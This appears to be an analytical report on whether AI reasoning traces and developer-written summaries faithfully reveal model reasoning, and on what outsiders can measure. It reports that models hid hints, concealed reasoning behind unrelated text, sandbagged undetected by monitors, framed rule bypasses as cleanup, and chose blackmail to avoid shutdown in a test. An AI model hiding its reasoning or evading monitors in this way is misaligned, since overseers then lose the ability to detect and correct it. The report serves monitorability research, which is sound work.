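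A trace can mention a hint without disclosing that the model relied on it. Suppose a trace includes a professor's preference for B, a plan to check it independently, and then a derivation of B. A keyword search would pass this trace because it mentions the professor. A stricter grader may fail it because it presents the derivation as the reason for the answer. The keyword search is good enough for checking whether the model saw the hint, but checking whether the trace gives an honest account of the answer requires the stricter grader, which may be wrong.

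Young had no human-labeled traces to check any of the graders against. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3.1-32B's median trace was 3,290 tokens long. The panel could therefore have missed an acknowledgment that came later, which may help explain why OLMo scored higher when Claude was the grader.

*Lie to Me* describes the ranking of the models as stable across graders, but the companion paper contradicts this. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when graded by the search and panel but seventh when graded by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Models near the top for one grader tend to do well with the other, but the ranking varies too much to show which of two mid-ranked models has the more honest traces.

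### What a missing mention proves

Some traces may fail the hint test even though the hint didn't affect the model's answer. In an early version of the test, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a hint to the right answer on questions it had previously got wrong. METR ran the same model twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong on the first run, it got 16 right on the second. If the second run had included hints, the test would have credited them for all 16 changes and marked the traces unfaithful for not mentioning them.

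Young's hints point to a wrong answer chosen at random, so an accidental match is less likely. But he compared only one run without the hint to one run with it, and the weakest model in his study got about half of the hard science questions wrong. A few of the switches to the hinted answer therefore probably happened by chance.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. The researchers first estimate the minimum share of successes due to the hint. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time without a hint and 80% with one. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 successes, or 75%. If a monitor reading the traces attributes 60% of the successes to the hint, its score is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The monitor isn't penalized for finding no influence where there may have been none.

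*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because any short account of a long computation leaves things out, and nobody should expect a model's internal computation to translate neatly into steps. The opposing paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), is concerned with people who overlook these omissions. It surveyed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

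The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. A trace that omits a hint may be an acceptable summary of the model's work, but the omission, whatever one calls it, still matters to a doctor who needs to know whether a patient's guess swayed the model.

### When the task is too hard to do silently

In its reply to the faithfulness studies, METR argues that a model uses its trace as a scratchpad, so the trace should be most informative when the model can't do the task without one. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to read "the answer is A", but it probably needs one to plan sabotage over many steps.

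To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems with whole-number answers, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change in which the expected answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR measured each clue's difficulty by asking the model to solve it without reasoning. If the model put less than about 1% probability on the right answer, METR classed the clue as requiring a trace. Every model could solve the three clues METR had copied from Anthropic without any reasoning.

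METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed one, a trace also passes if it shows every major step of working the clue out, even if it gives a false source for the numbers. The dream example meets only the relaxed definition.

The models were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even with complex clues, but they were almost always faithful by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the work, and METR wasn't sure about those.

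METR then measured monitorability directly, using OpenAI's o3 as a detector. It gave o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught 99% of the runs that used clues needing no reasoning, even though traces often didn't mention those clues.

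That result is much better than the hint tests suggested, but METR's setup made detection easier. Its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompts also left odd features in the traces. Because the problems were too hard for the models, a trace that suddenly produced the right number was suspicious in itself. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, by contrast, a model can write a passable argument for almost any option.

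The detector's error rate would also be a problem in ordinary use. If one trace in 1,000 involved real misconduct, the detector would almost certainly flag it, but it would also flag about 38 innocent traces, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. That might be acceptable if people can review the flags, but a flag alone is a poor basis for accusing a model of misconduct.

METR limits the claim to complex behavior. It expects that traces may reveal little when a model discriminates while screening résumés, flatters a user, or behaves slightly differently in a test, since none of these requires much planning. This fits the low rates Young found for hints appealing to authority or consistency. The hint tests and METR's experiments mostly cover different kinds of influence, so they conflict less than they seem to.

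In July 2025, shortly before METR published its reply, Korbak and 40 co-authors took a similar view in a joint paper on monitorability. The group included several OpenAI researchers and called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. METR lists three ways the trace could lose this value: models could become able to do the dangerous tasks without one, developers could adopt designs that don't write one, or training could push the text away from natural language.

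### Checking the trace against the model's internals

All of these tests infer the model's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. METR calls the lack of any direct record of that reasoning a basic obstacle for the field. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for such a record in its activations. They often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. If the probe succeeds where a reader of the trace fails, the model had information it did not write down.

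Young cites work that uses probes in this way and considers it promising for finding gaps that readers of the text can't see. But finding information in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model used it. For example, the internal pattern that Ward and colleagues linked to backtracking sometimes appeared when the model did not backtrack. Activations can reveal that a trace is incomplete, but they don't yet provide a full account of the model's reasoning.

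### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence about a current closed model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models."

OpenAI used a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025), in which one model does a task and another, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. Some are hint tests, in which the monitor must say whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems in a proof, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

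*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula for the score that OpenAI used:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero because it also flags every negative case. METR's detector would score about 0.96 (0.993 × 0.962).

OpenAI ran each test with three monitors. One read only the trace, one read only the model's actions and final answers, and one read both. With the trace-only monitor, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including a larger number that are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote long traces.

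The gap did not close everywhere. In one set of health questions, apparently about whether a patient's stated opinion sways the model, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a rationale that seemed independent of it. The hint test was designed to find this kind of failure. However, Astra's final answers on these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly called it a bypass.

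Monitors that read only actions and answers generally scored higher with Astra than with Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test where the models had to smuggle out confidential figures, monitors scored higher with Astra because it hid the figures more clumsily.

With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. OpenAI cites the UK's AI Security Institute as suggesting that the length of tasks Astra can complete without a trace, measured by how long they would take a person, may have grown about tenfold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate, describes its figure as a rough guess, partly because the available tests contain too few long problems. If these estimates are even roughly right, some tasks that METR would have classed as requiring a trace in 2025 no longer require one.

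Astra can also control what it writes in its trace. OpenAI gave models questions with instructions for the trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol named William Clark in their traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and still answered correctly.

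A reader could learn nothing from that trace about how Astra arrived at the name, but recalling a name is about the simplest kind of task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that evasion is probably limited to tasks the model can do without a trace. METR's basic claim still holds, but for fewer tasks than before.

OpenAI does not know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces during training, and quite confident that a change of architecture did not cause the greater control. Fortune (2026) reported concern about Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that runs text through the same layers of the model several times so it can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about what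 would happen if other companies adopted the design and took it further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the company's findings so far come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This caution applies to the results on evasion and control, but not to the drop in the ordinary monitoring tests, which appeared without any such instruction. The overview also says that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

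Outsiders can run the public tests on models whose traces they can read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare Beam, a new model, with the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash, and matches the two for output length because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. Outsiders can't repeat the trace-only part of OpenAI's comparison without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI says the monitor misread Astra's wording in some of the coding tests, and outsiders can't check that either.

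### What a reader can conclude

A raw trace is good evidence that the model expressed a consideration or stated a plan. If a trace contains a plan to disable a log and the log then stops recording, an investigator has strong grounds to think the model disabled it on purpose. The plan might still be a habit of phrasing, or the result of an instruction about what to write, as in Astra's daydream about the mug. The investigator can check the prompt for such an instruction, and the fact that the log stopped makes it less likely that the plan was only a habit of phrasing.

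The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a professor's opinion changed a model's answer, and the trace doesn't mention the professor. Suppose also that traces mention the professor only when the opinion had an effect, which makes the absence of a mention as informative as possible. If traces mention 70% of real influences, close to Young's overall figure, the chance falls to about 23%. At the 25% rate that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it falls only to about 43%, so the investigator has learned little.

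A trace alone cannot show that a particular step caused the answer. Showing that takes an experiment, such as resampling from the middle of the trace, so researchers need control of the model as well as the text of the trace.

How much outsiders lose when the raw trace is hidden therefore depends on what they want to learn. To detect simple influences such as flattery or deference, they can still ask a closed model the same question many times, with and without mentioning the professor, and see how often the answer changes. This establishes the influence more reliably than reading the trace would. But they can't tell whether the model acknowledged the influence in its reasoning. Young found that open models did so far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

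The loss is greatest for long tasks and for questions about intent. When a model does badly on a test, for example, OpenAI says it is hard to tell from the actions alone whether the model couldn't do the task or was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. A trace in which the model states its choice would settle much of the question, but OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without being detected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging.

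Measuring how far traces can be trusted also requires access to them. A finding about R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence about Astra, because monitorability changed so much between two successive OpenAI models. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and could read its traces for two days. But Apollo had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it counted how often Astra's traces mentioned that it was being tested.

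## How faithfully does a developer's summary represent the raw trace?

Unlike Apollo Research, ordinary customers see only summaries. A summary can't be better evidence than the trace behind it, and it may be much worse.

Summary fidelity is the degree to which a reasoning summary keeps what the raw trace says and adds nothing to it. Suppose a model is repairing a program and its trace reads, "The date test fails. I could edit the test, but the parser is probably at fault." A summary could misrepresent this in three ways:

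- **Omission:** it leaves out the idea of editing the test.
- **Distortion:** it says that the parser is at fault, which turns a guess into a finding.
- **Addition:** it says that the model ran the tests again, which the trace never mentions.

Every summary has to omit something, and whether an omission matters depends on the reader. If the summary drops the idea of editing the test, a programmer who wants to fix the parser loses nothing, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model considers tampering with tests loses the only relevant sentence.

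### Who writes the summary

At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it, so the reasoning model cannot correct mistakes in it. If a user later asks about a sentence in the summary, the question is about text the reasoning model was never given.

Anthropic also says that summaries can stream, so the user receives them piece by piece with little delay. If the summarizer starts before the trace is finished, it has to select what to keep before the rest of the reasoning is available, so it may keep an idea that looks important early on but later turns out to be wrong.

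OpenAI has said less about its method. Zhang and colleagues, who had to imitate GPT summaries for their distillation study, note that nobody outside the company knows how it produces them. A forum thread started by JD42, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the "auto" setting usually meant "detailed" at the time but might offer finer levels in the future. A program that requests "auto" could therefore start receiving a different kind of summary even if neither its code nor the reasoning model had changed.

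OpenAI has changed its summarizer. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the company had improved the process for GPT-5 models and planned to extend the improvements to o3. A researcher who counted expressions of doubt in o3's summaries before and after such a change might find half as many afterward, even if o3 itself had stayed the same.

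### The claim that key ideas survive

Anthropic says its summaries preserve "key ideas", but it doesn't define the term or cite a test of the claim. None of the three developers appears to have published a measurement of how often its summaries leave out, change or invent something.

Outside proposals for more disclosure have also paid little attention to summaries. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about monitoring their models' reasoning. From 21 candidates, they chose five indicators that developers should report:

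- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw traces and check relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can follow the traces;
- how faithful the traces are;
- how much harmful behavior escapes the monitor;
- how much the traces help a monitor that can already see the model's actions.

All five concern the raw trace, which makes sense for a proposal about monitoring by developers and independent evaluators. But even if a developer reported all five, customers still would not know whether the summaries they see match the traces.

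Research on ordinary documents suggests that developers should test their summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries beat those of five language models in about 68% of comparisons on faithfulness to the source. When the models checked and revised their work, the figure fell to 64%, plausibly because the models dropped material they were unsure of. Dropping such material may improve the summary of a report, but in a reasoning trace the uncertain passages are often the ones a reader most needs to see.

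### How much shorter is the summary?

The compression ratio is the number of tokens in the trace divided by the number in the summary. Zhang and colleagues found a median ratio of about 4.2 for GPT-5.4 mini, whose median summary was about 592 tokens long. They left out empty summaries; including them would have made the losses look greater. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of about five for Claude models working on programming problems.

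These ratios measure how much text is removed, not how much information. Traces are often repetitive, so a fourfold cut might remove only repetition, or it might remove every approach the model tried and abandoned. The ratio also varies: one of the Claude summaries that Panfilov and colleagues reproduce is almost as long as its trace.

A reader also can't tell from a summary's length or style how much of the trace was lost. Zhang and colleagues had a small open-weight model summarize R1's traces in imitation of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. The imitations had a median length of 537 tokens, close to the real summaries' 592. About 94% of the imitations and 93% of the real summaries had sections with bold headings, and 97% of both groups used first-person prose.

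But R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini's were probably around 2,500 (592 × 4.2). The imitations therefore condensed R1's traces about elevenfold, a rough figure because it compares an average with a median. The two sets of summaries looked alike even though the imitations condensed the reasoning more than twice as much.

### Empty summaries

Sometimes a user gets no summary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it how the court would rule, using three sets of instructions.

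| Instructions to the model | Average hidden reasoning (tokens) | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description of the task | 1,709 | 50% |
| A legal expert's four-step method | 2,016 | 20% |
| A method the model drew from the court's official guide | 3,550 | 7% |

The percentages correspond to 15, 6 and 2 of the 30 cases, but the token averages cover only 22 cases. Raina and colleagues scored only the model's visible legal assessments. They thought the summaries might be unfaithful and concluded that the summaries contained "nothing reliable to score".

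Empty summaries were less common under the instructions that produced more reasoning. If OpenAI's system tends to skip short traces, longer traces will be overrepresented in the sample of a researcher who studies only the summaries that arrive. But the instructions in the three settings also differed in content, so comparing them can't establish that length was the cause. The requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to developers, and the study doesn't show where the missing text was lost.

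Tools, such as a search function, are another possible cause. One user in the o3 forum thread reported getting no summary in more than 90% of calls, despite asking for a detailed one. The apparent staff member replied that this was "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. o3's summaries were therefore least dependable when tools let the model do more than write text, such as edit files. OpenAI may have fixed this since.

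An empty summary at least makes the loss obvious. A fluent summary that omits the important part does not.

### Comparing summaries with traces

Panfilov and colleagues appear to have published the only direct comparison of closed models' summaries with their raw traces. They obtained the traces through an API flaw. They reported the flaw to the providers before publication, and the providers have since fixed it.

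The comparison used problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers kept a recovered trace only if its length was within 5% of the reasoning token count the developer reported. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, one per problem. The researchers used language models to flag possible discrepancies, then inspected every trace and its summary themselves.

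In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Many of these answers probably came from memory, since the problems had been public for more than a year. The calculation that followed may therefore have contributed nothing to the answer. The same possibility came up earlier with the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, but here the early appearance of the answer is a clue.

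By the researchers' count, eight of the nine summaries also gave the answer in advance. This is some evidence of faithfulness, because the summaries kept a detail that makes the derivation look less impressive. With only nine cases, though, the true rate could be from about 52% to nearly 100%.

The ninth case is a problem about a rectangle inside a circle. The trace begins "The answer is 293" and continues "Let me verify by computing", which the summary replaces with "Let me set up coordinates". Panfilov and colleagues argue that a reader could mistake the check for the source of the answer. But the distortion is small, because the summary they reproduce also begins with "The answer is 293", and an attentive reader could still notice that the answer came before the calculation.

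A problem about a pentagon provides a clearer example of omission. Opus's trace begins by calling it a known AIME problem and giving the correct answer, 60. The summary begins with the law of cosines, as if the model were solving the problem from scratch. This summary matches neither the eight that gave the answer first nor the ninth, so the example probably comes from outside the group of 18.

In another problem, which asks for the area of a region on a plane, the summarizer removed an expression of doubt. In the trace, the model writes 225√3/2 with a question mark, abandons it, and calculates the correct area, 507√3. The summary presents the abandoned guess as the area and gives the calculated value two sentences later, so a reader sees two conflicting areas and no sign that the first was a guess. The same summary does mention that the model is "verifying the answer", a kind of remark missing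 from the summary of the circle problem. Such remarks evidently survive in some summaries of the same model's reasoning and not in others.

Panfilov and colleagues give no error counts for the 15 GPT-5.6 Sol pairs, but they reproduce one pair that contains all three kinds of error. The problem is to find the probability that the last word contains G when twelve letters are paired at random to make six two-letter words and the words are listed alphabetically. In its trace, Sol calculates that 1,920 of the 10,395 pairings are favorable and reduces the fraction to 128/693. The trace ends with notes on how to present the answer.

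The summary covers only those closing notes and omits all of the mathematics. It describes a step-by-step approach as "a great way to clarify things", but the reproduced portion of the trace mentions only that the user asked for one. The trace also contains "unique first", which probably means that no two words begin with the same letter. The summarizer turned this into a plan to focus on "unique words first", which makes no sense in the problem.

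The remark about clarifying things resembles the "hint of that charm" in OpenAI's example about the capital of France. At least some of this friendly commentary seems to come from the summarizer rather than from the model's reasoning.

The smaller differences are weaker evidence because the length check can miss errors in short phrases. In a trace of 600 tokens, a 5% tolerance allows a difference of 30 tokens. "Let me verify by computing" is only about five, so the recovery process could have changed it without failing the check. A recovery error is much less likely to explain why Sol's summary lacks a page of calculations.

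The sample is also incomplete, since the 2025 AIME had 30 problems and the comparison is missing 12 of them for Opus and 15 for Sol. Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries among the traces they read, but 33 pairs are too few to estimate a rate, especially for other kinds of task. In mathematics a reader can redo the calculation and reject the wrong area, but there is usually no such check for a summary of a model's legal or medical reasoning.

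### When the trace is hard to read

Panfilov and colleagues also found GPT traces written in compressed, broken English. They asked GPT-5 to reason privately about an obscure chemistry topic and reply only "Ready". The recovered trace begins, "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic and work through." The gist is clear, but later passages run fragments together and are much harder to follow. The recovery process may have caused some of these oddities, although the recovered text was the same length as the reported reasoning.

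The request was unusual, but the researchers found similar language in coding sessions that users had published online. They say this language appears more often in GPT models, including Sol, than in Claude or Gemini, and they compare it with o3's odd vocabulary. They don't report how common the language is.

A summarizer can hide this language, as it did in Sol's letter-pairing trace. It turned Sol's note "Let's formulate no extraneous" into a sentence about not including extraneous details. That seems to preserve the meaning, and most users would prefer the summary. But Davies and Bearman want developers to report how easily a person can follow a model's traces, and a score based on summaries could stay high even if the traces became unreadable.

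The summarizer also has to interpret unclear wording, such as "unique first". When it misinterprets the wording, the reader gets a clear sentence with the wrong meaning and no sign that the original was unclear.

### How a developer could measure fidelity

A developer has both the traces and the summaries, so it could measure fidelity without any recovery process. A laboratory with an open-weight model could do the same for its own summarizer. The test could work like this:

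1. Take traces from many kinds of task and label their statements by type, such as calculations, plans, doubts, abandoned approaches and remarks about being tested.
2. Summarize each trace several times with the summarizer that customers get.
3. Check whether each labeled statement survives intact, survives with a changed meaning, or disappears.
4. Look for the basis of each statement in the summary, and mark those that have none.

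The results give three rates, the first two calculated separately for each type of statement:

omission rate = statements missing from the summary ÷ statements in the trace

distortion rate = statements with a changed meaning ÷ statements that appear in the summary

addition rate = summary statements with no basis in the trace ÷ all summary statements

Separate omission rates for each type of statement matter because an overall rate can hide the loss of rare types. Suppose a trace contains 40 calculations and 2 expressions of doubt, and the summary keeps 36 of the calculations but neither expression of doubt. The overall omission rate is 6 out of 42, or 14%, while the rate for expressions of doubt is 100%.

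*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines whether open-weight models' traces acknowledge the influence of a misleading hint. A laboratory could summarize those traces and count how many of the acknowledgments appear in the summaries.

Statements of bad intent are harder to test because they are rare. If one trace in 1,000 contains a plan to fake a result, a random sample of 5,000 traces would include only about five. The tester could instead insert a sentence such as "I'll skip this check and report that it passed" into an ordinary trace and summarize both versions. This would take little compute, since the reasoning model wouldn't have to run again.

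People would need to check some of the scores by hand, because deciding whether a summary has changed the trace's meaning takes judgment. Young's three graders disagreed widely about whether traces acknowledged hints, and graders of summaries could disagree just as much.

The developer could also test whether the lost material matters for monitoring. It would give the raw traces to one copy of a monitor and the summaries to another, then ask both the same question about the model's behavior. If both copies clear 95% of innocent cases, but the one reading traces catches 90% of real cases and the one reading summaries catches only 60%, the g-mean² score described earlier falls from about 0.86 to 0.57. How much of the text a summary keeps does not determine how well it does on this test.

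A developer could publish these rates while keeping the traces private, which would give competitors almost nothing they could use for distillation. The figures would need a date and a summarizer version, since a new summarizer could make them obsolete. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer a way to run their summarizers on someone else's traces, so an open-weight laboratory's results would show only what its own summarizer loses.

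## Which questions become unanswerable from outside?

Developers have not published error rates for their summaries, so outsiders have to decide for themselves which questions they can answer from a summary. Apple researchers faced a version of this problem in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), when they tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They worked mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models because they could read those models' traces, unlike those of OpenAI's o-series.

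"The Illusion of Thinking" could report only how often OpenAI's o3-mini solved a puzzle and how many tokens it used. For Claude, the paper could also check every solution in the trace with a puzzle simulator. When Claude solved a puzzle, the correct solution tended to appear early in the trace if the puzzle was easy and later if it was harder. When Claude failed, it often fixed on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of its tokens there. An outsider can't repeat this analysis on a current Claude model, because the summary of its trace may omit failed solutions and doesn't show how far into the trace the correct one appeared.

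Other questions about reasoning models also differ in the evidence they need.

| Question | Evidence it needs | With only a summary | With no reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model consider but leave out of its answer? | The trace | Readers see what the summarizer kept, and a missing item proves little | Readers see only what the answer mentions |
| How often did it do so? | Many traces | The rate depends on both the model and the summarizer | Answers give a minimum at best |
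| Which step changed the answer? | The trace, and a way to alter it and restart the model | Readers can suspect a step but not test it | Readers can't even suggest a step |
| Does a trait of the trace differ between model generations? | Traces from both models | A new summarizer could have caused the difference | Researchers have no text to compare |
| Is the trace legible? | The original wording | Readers can judge only the summarizer's prose | Readers can't judge it |
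| Is the model accurate and consistent, and does a changed prompt change its answer? | Answers | Researchers can still measure this | Researchers can still measure this |

### What answers leave out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young used the hint test on 12 open-weight models to compare their traces with their answers. He took 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

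| Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The traces mentioned the hint in 9,222 responses. Someone reading only the answers would miss 5,820 of those mentions, or 63%, and could not distinguish those responses from the 1,236 in which neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint.

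The loss varied greatly by model. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the trace but not in the answer in only 19.6% of responses. Across kinds of hint, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer did not in 72.2% of responses to hints about the model's own earlier answer, 62.7% for a stolen answer key and 38.7% for a professor's opinion.

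Many of these answers were a single letter, so the format often explained the omission as much as concealment did. Another model, Step-3.5-Flash, argued for A in its trace on an anatomy question, noted that the answer key listed C, and decided to go with C. Its answer was just "C", with no mention of the key.

Other answers were misleading. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. According to R1's trace, medical knowledge supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. R1 answered D and explained that these patients produce more dilute urine, an argument that did not appear in its trace. Someone who saw only the answer would have read a plausible medical explanation for a choice R1 made because of the hint.

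The 63% figure may be too high. Young's keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded nearly the same responses for his earlier study, it found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of traces, compared with 87.8% in this one. Even at the lower rate, the answers would leave out a little over half of the acknowledgments, assuming every mention in an answer was genuine. Young tested no closed models, and their answers may be more or less candid.

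OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

### When a changed summarizer looks like a changed model

Readers of summaries should recover some of the mentions that answers omit, but they can't tell how many. Suppose a researcher collects summaries from a closed model and finds that 42% of them mention a cue, such as a professor's opinion. The observed rate depends on three quantities that the researcher can't see:

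- r is the share of raw traces that mention the cue.
- k is the share of those mentions that the summary keeps.
- f is the share of traces without a mention whose summaries falsely add one.

The share of summaries that mention the cue is then:

s = rk + (1 − r)f

Suppose the summarizer never adds a false mention of the cue, so f = 0 and r = 0.42 ÷ k. The true rate, r, could then be anywhere from 42%, if the summarizer keeps every mention, to 100%, if it keeps only 42% of them. If the summarizer sometimes adds false mentions, r could be even lower. With f = 5% and k = 100%, for example, r is about 39%.

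Collecting more summaries doesn't solve this. With 10,000 of them, the researcher would know s to within about one percentage point, but r could still be anywhere in the same range.

The problem gets worse when the researcher compares two generations of a model. In this invented example, f is zero throughout:

| Case | Traces that mention the cue (r) | Mentions the summary keeps (k) | Summaries that mention the cue (s) |
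|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| New model mentions the cue less | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| New summarizer keeps fewer mentions | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| Model mentions it less, summarizer keeps more | 45% | 93% | 42% |

In the two middle cases, the researcher sees the same fall from 42% to 21%, although the model's traces changed in only one of them. In the last case, the model acknowledges the cue less often than before, but the summaries show no change.

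Mythos Preview's summaries lack the detailed opening lines that Opus 4.6's have, a documented change that could distort comparisons between the two models. If both models wrote "this looks like a test" in the first line of their traces, Opus 4.6's summary would be more likely to include the remark. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that Mythos Preview recognized fewer tests.

If we treat the final answer as a very short summary of the trace, Young's data show how large the error can be. Across his 12 models, the answers kept 37% of the traces' mentions of the hint and added a mention in about 4% of cases where the trace had none. Overall, 88% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 33% of answers did. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned it.

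Outsiders can still use answers to estimate a minimum for how often traces mention the hint. In Young's data, nearly 99% of the answers that mentioned the hint came with a trace that also mentioned it. If closed models behave similarly, an answer that mentions the hint is good evidence that the trace does too, but outsiders can infer very little about the trace from an answer that omits it.

A developer could narrow the range for r without releasing any traces. If tests showed that its summarizer kept between 80% and 90% of such mentions and added false ones to no more than 2% of the traces that had none, an observed rate of 42% would put r between about 45% and 53%.

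### The experiments outsiders can't run

Even a perfect summary wouldn't show which step changed the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) demonstrates why with a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models.

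Some of these traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the motive for the blackmail. To test whether it was, Macar and colleagues removed each sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Because the model might express the same idea later, they also counted how many removals it took before the idea stayed out of the trace.

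Statements about survival usually disappeared after one to four removals, and their absence barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Their importance score was about 0.001 to 0.003. On the same kind of measure, the sentence in the earlier example that reversed a 20% to 80% split scored 0.83. Sentences in which the model planned how to use the affair had more influence.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that the models lack any drive for self-preservation. But the result is a reason for caution about summaries as well as traces, because even a summary that quoted the sentence about survival word for word would lead a reader to the same doubtful explanation.

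To study how an unmentioned suggestion affects a trace, the same researchers gave a model distilled from R1 multiple-choice questions with a professor's wrong suggestion. They selected 40 traces that followed the suggestion without mentioning it, then deleted the suggestion from each question, added the opening of the trace, and let the model finish. As they included more of the trace, the model chose the professor's answer more often, usually gradually. In the larger set of traces from this test, the word "wait" was 30% less common when the model had received a suggestion. The bias was spread over many small choices, so readers would have had trouble finding a single false statement even in the full text.

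*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a smaller intervention. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in one step of a trace, then added the words "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. They call a step "true thinking" if it has a real effect on the answer and "decorative thinking" if it has little effect. In the divisor example from the first section, a researcher could change the remainder 147 to 149. If the model still answered 21, it probably didn't need the written remainder.

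All of these experiments require a researcher to change the trace or cut it short. Anthropic's customers can't do that with an encrypted reasoning block, which they must send back unchanged.

Other restrictions rule out some possible workarounds. Mythos Preview and all Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject "prefilled" answers, in which a programmer writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues. Researchers could otherwise use prefilling to force an early answer or test how a model completes a flawed argument. Older Claude models accept prefilled answers only with reasoning turned off, so prefilling never let researchers restart a hidden trace.

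Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and all later Claude models also reject non-default sampling settings. One of these, temperature, controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Researchers can still ask the same question 100 times and record the range of answers, but they can't lower the temperature to see whether an odd answer disappears when the model sticks to its most likely tokens.

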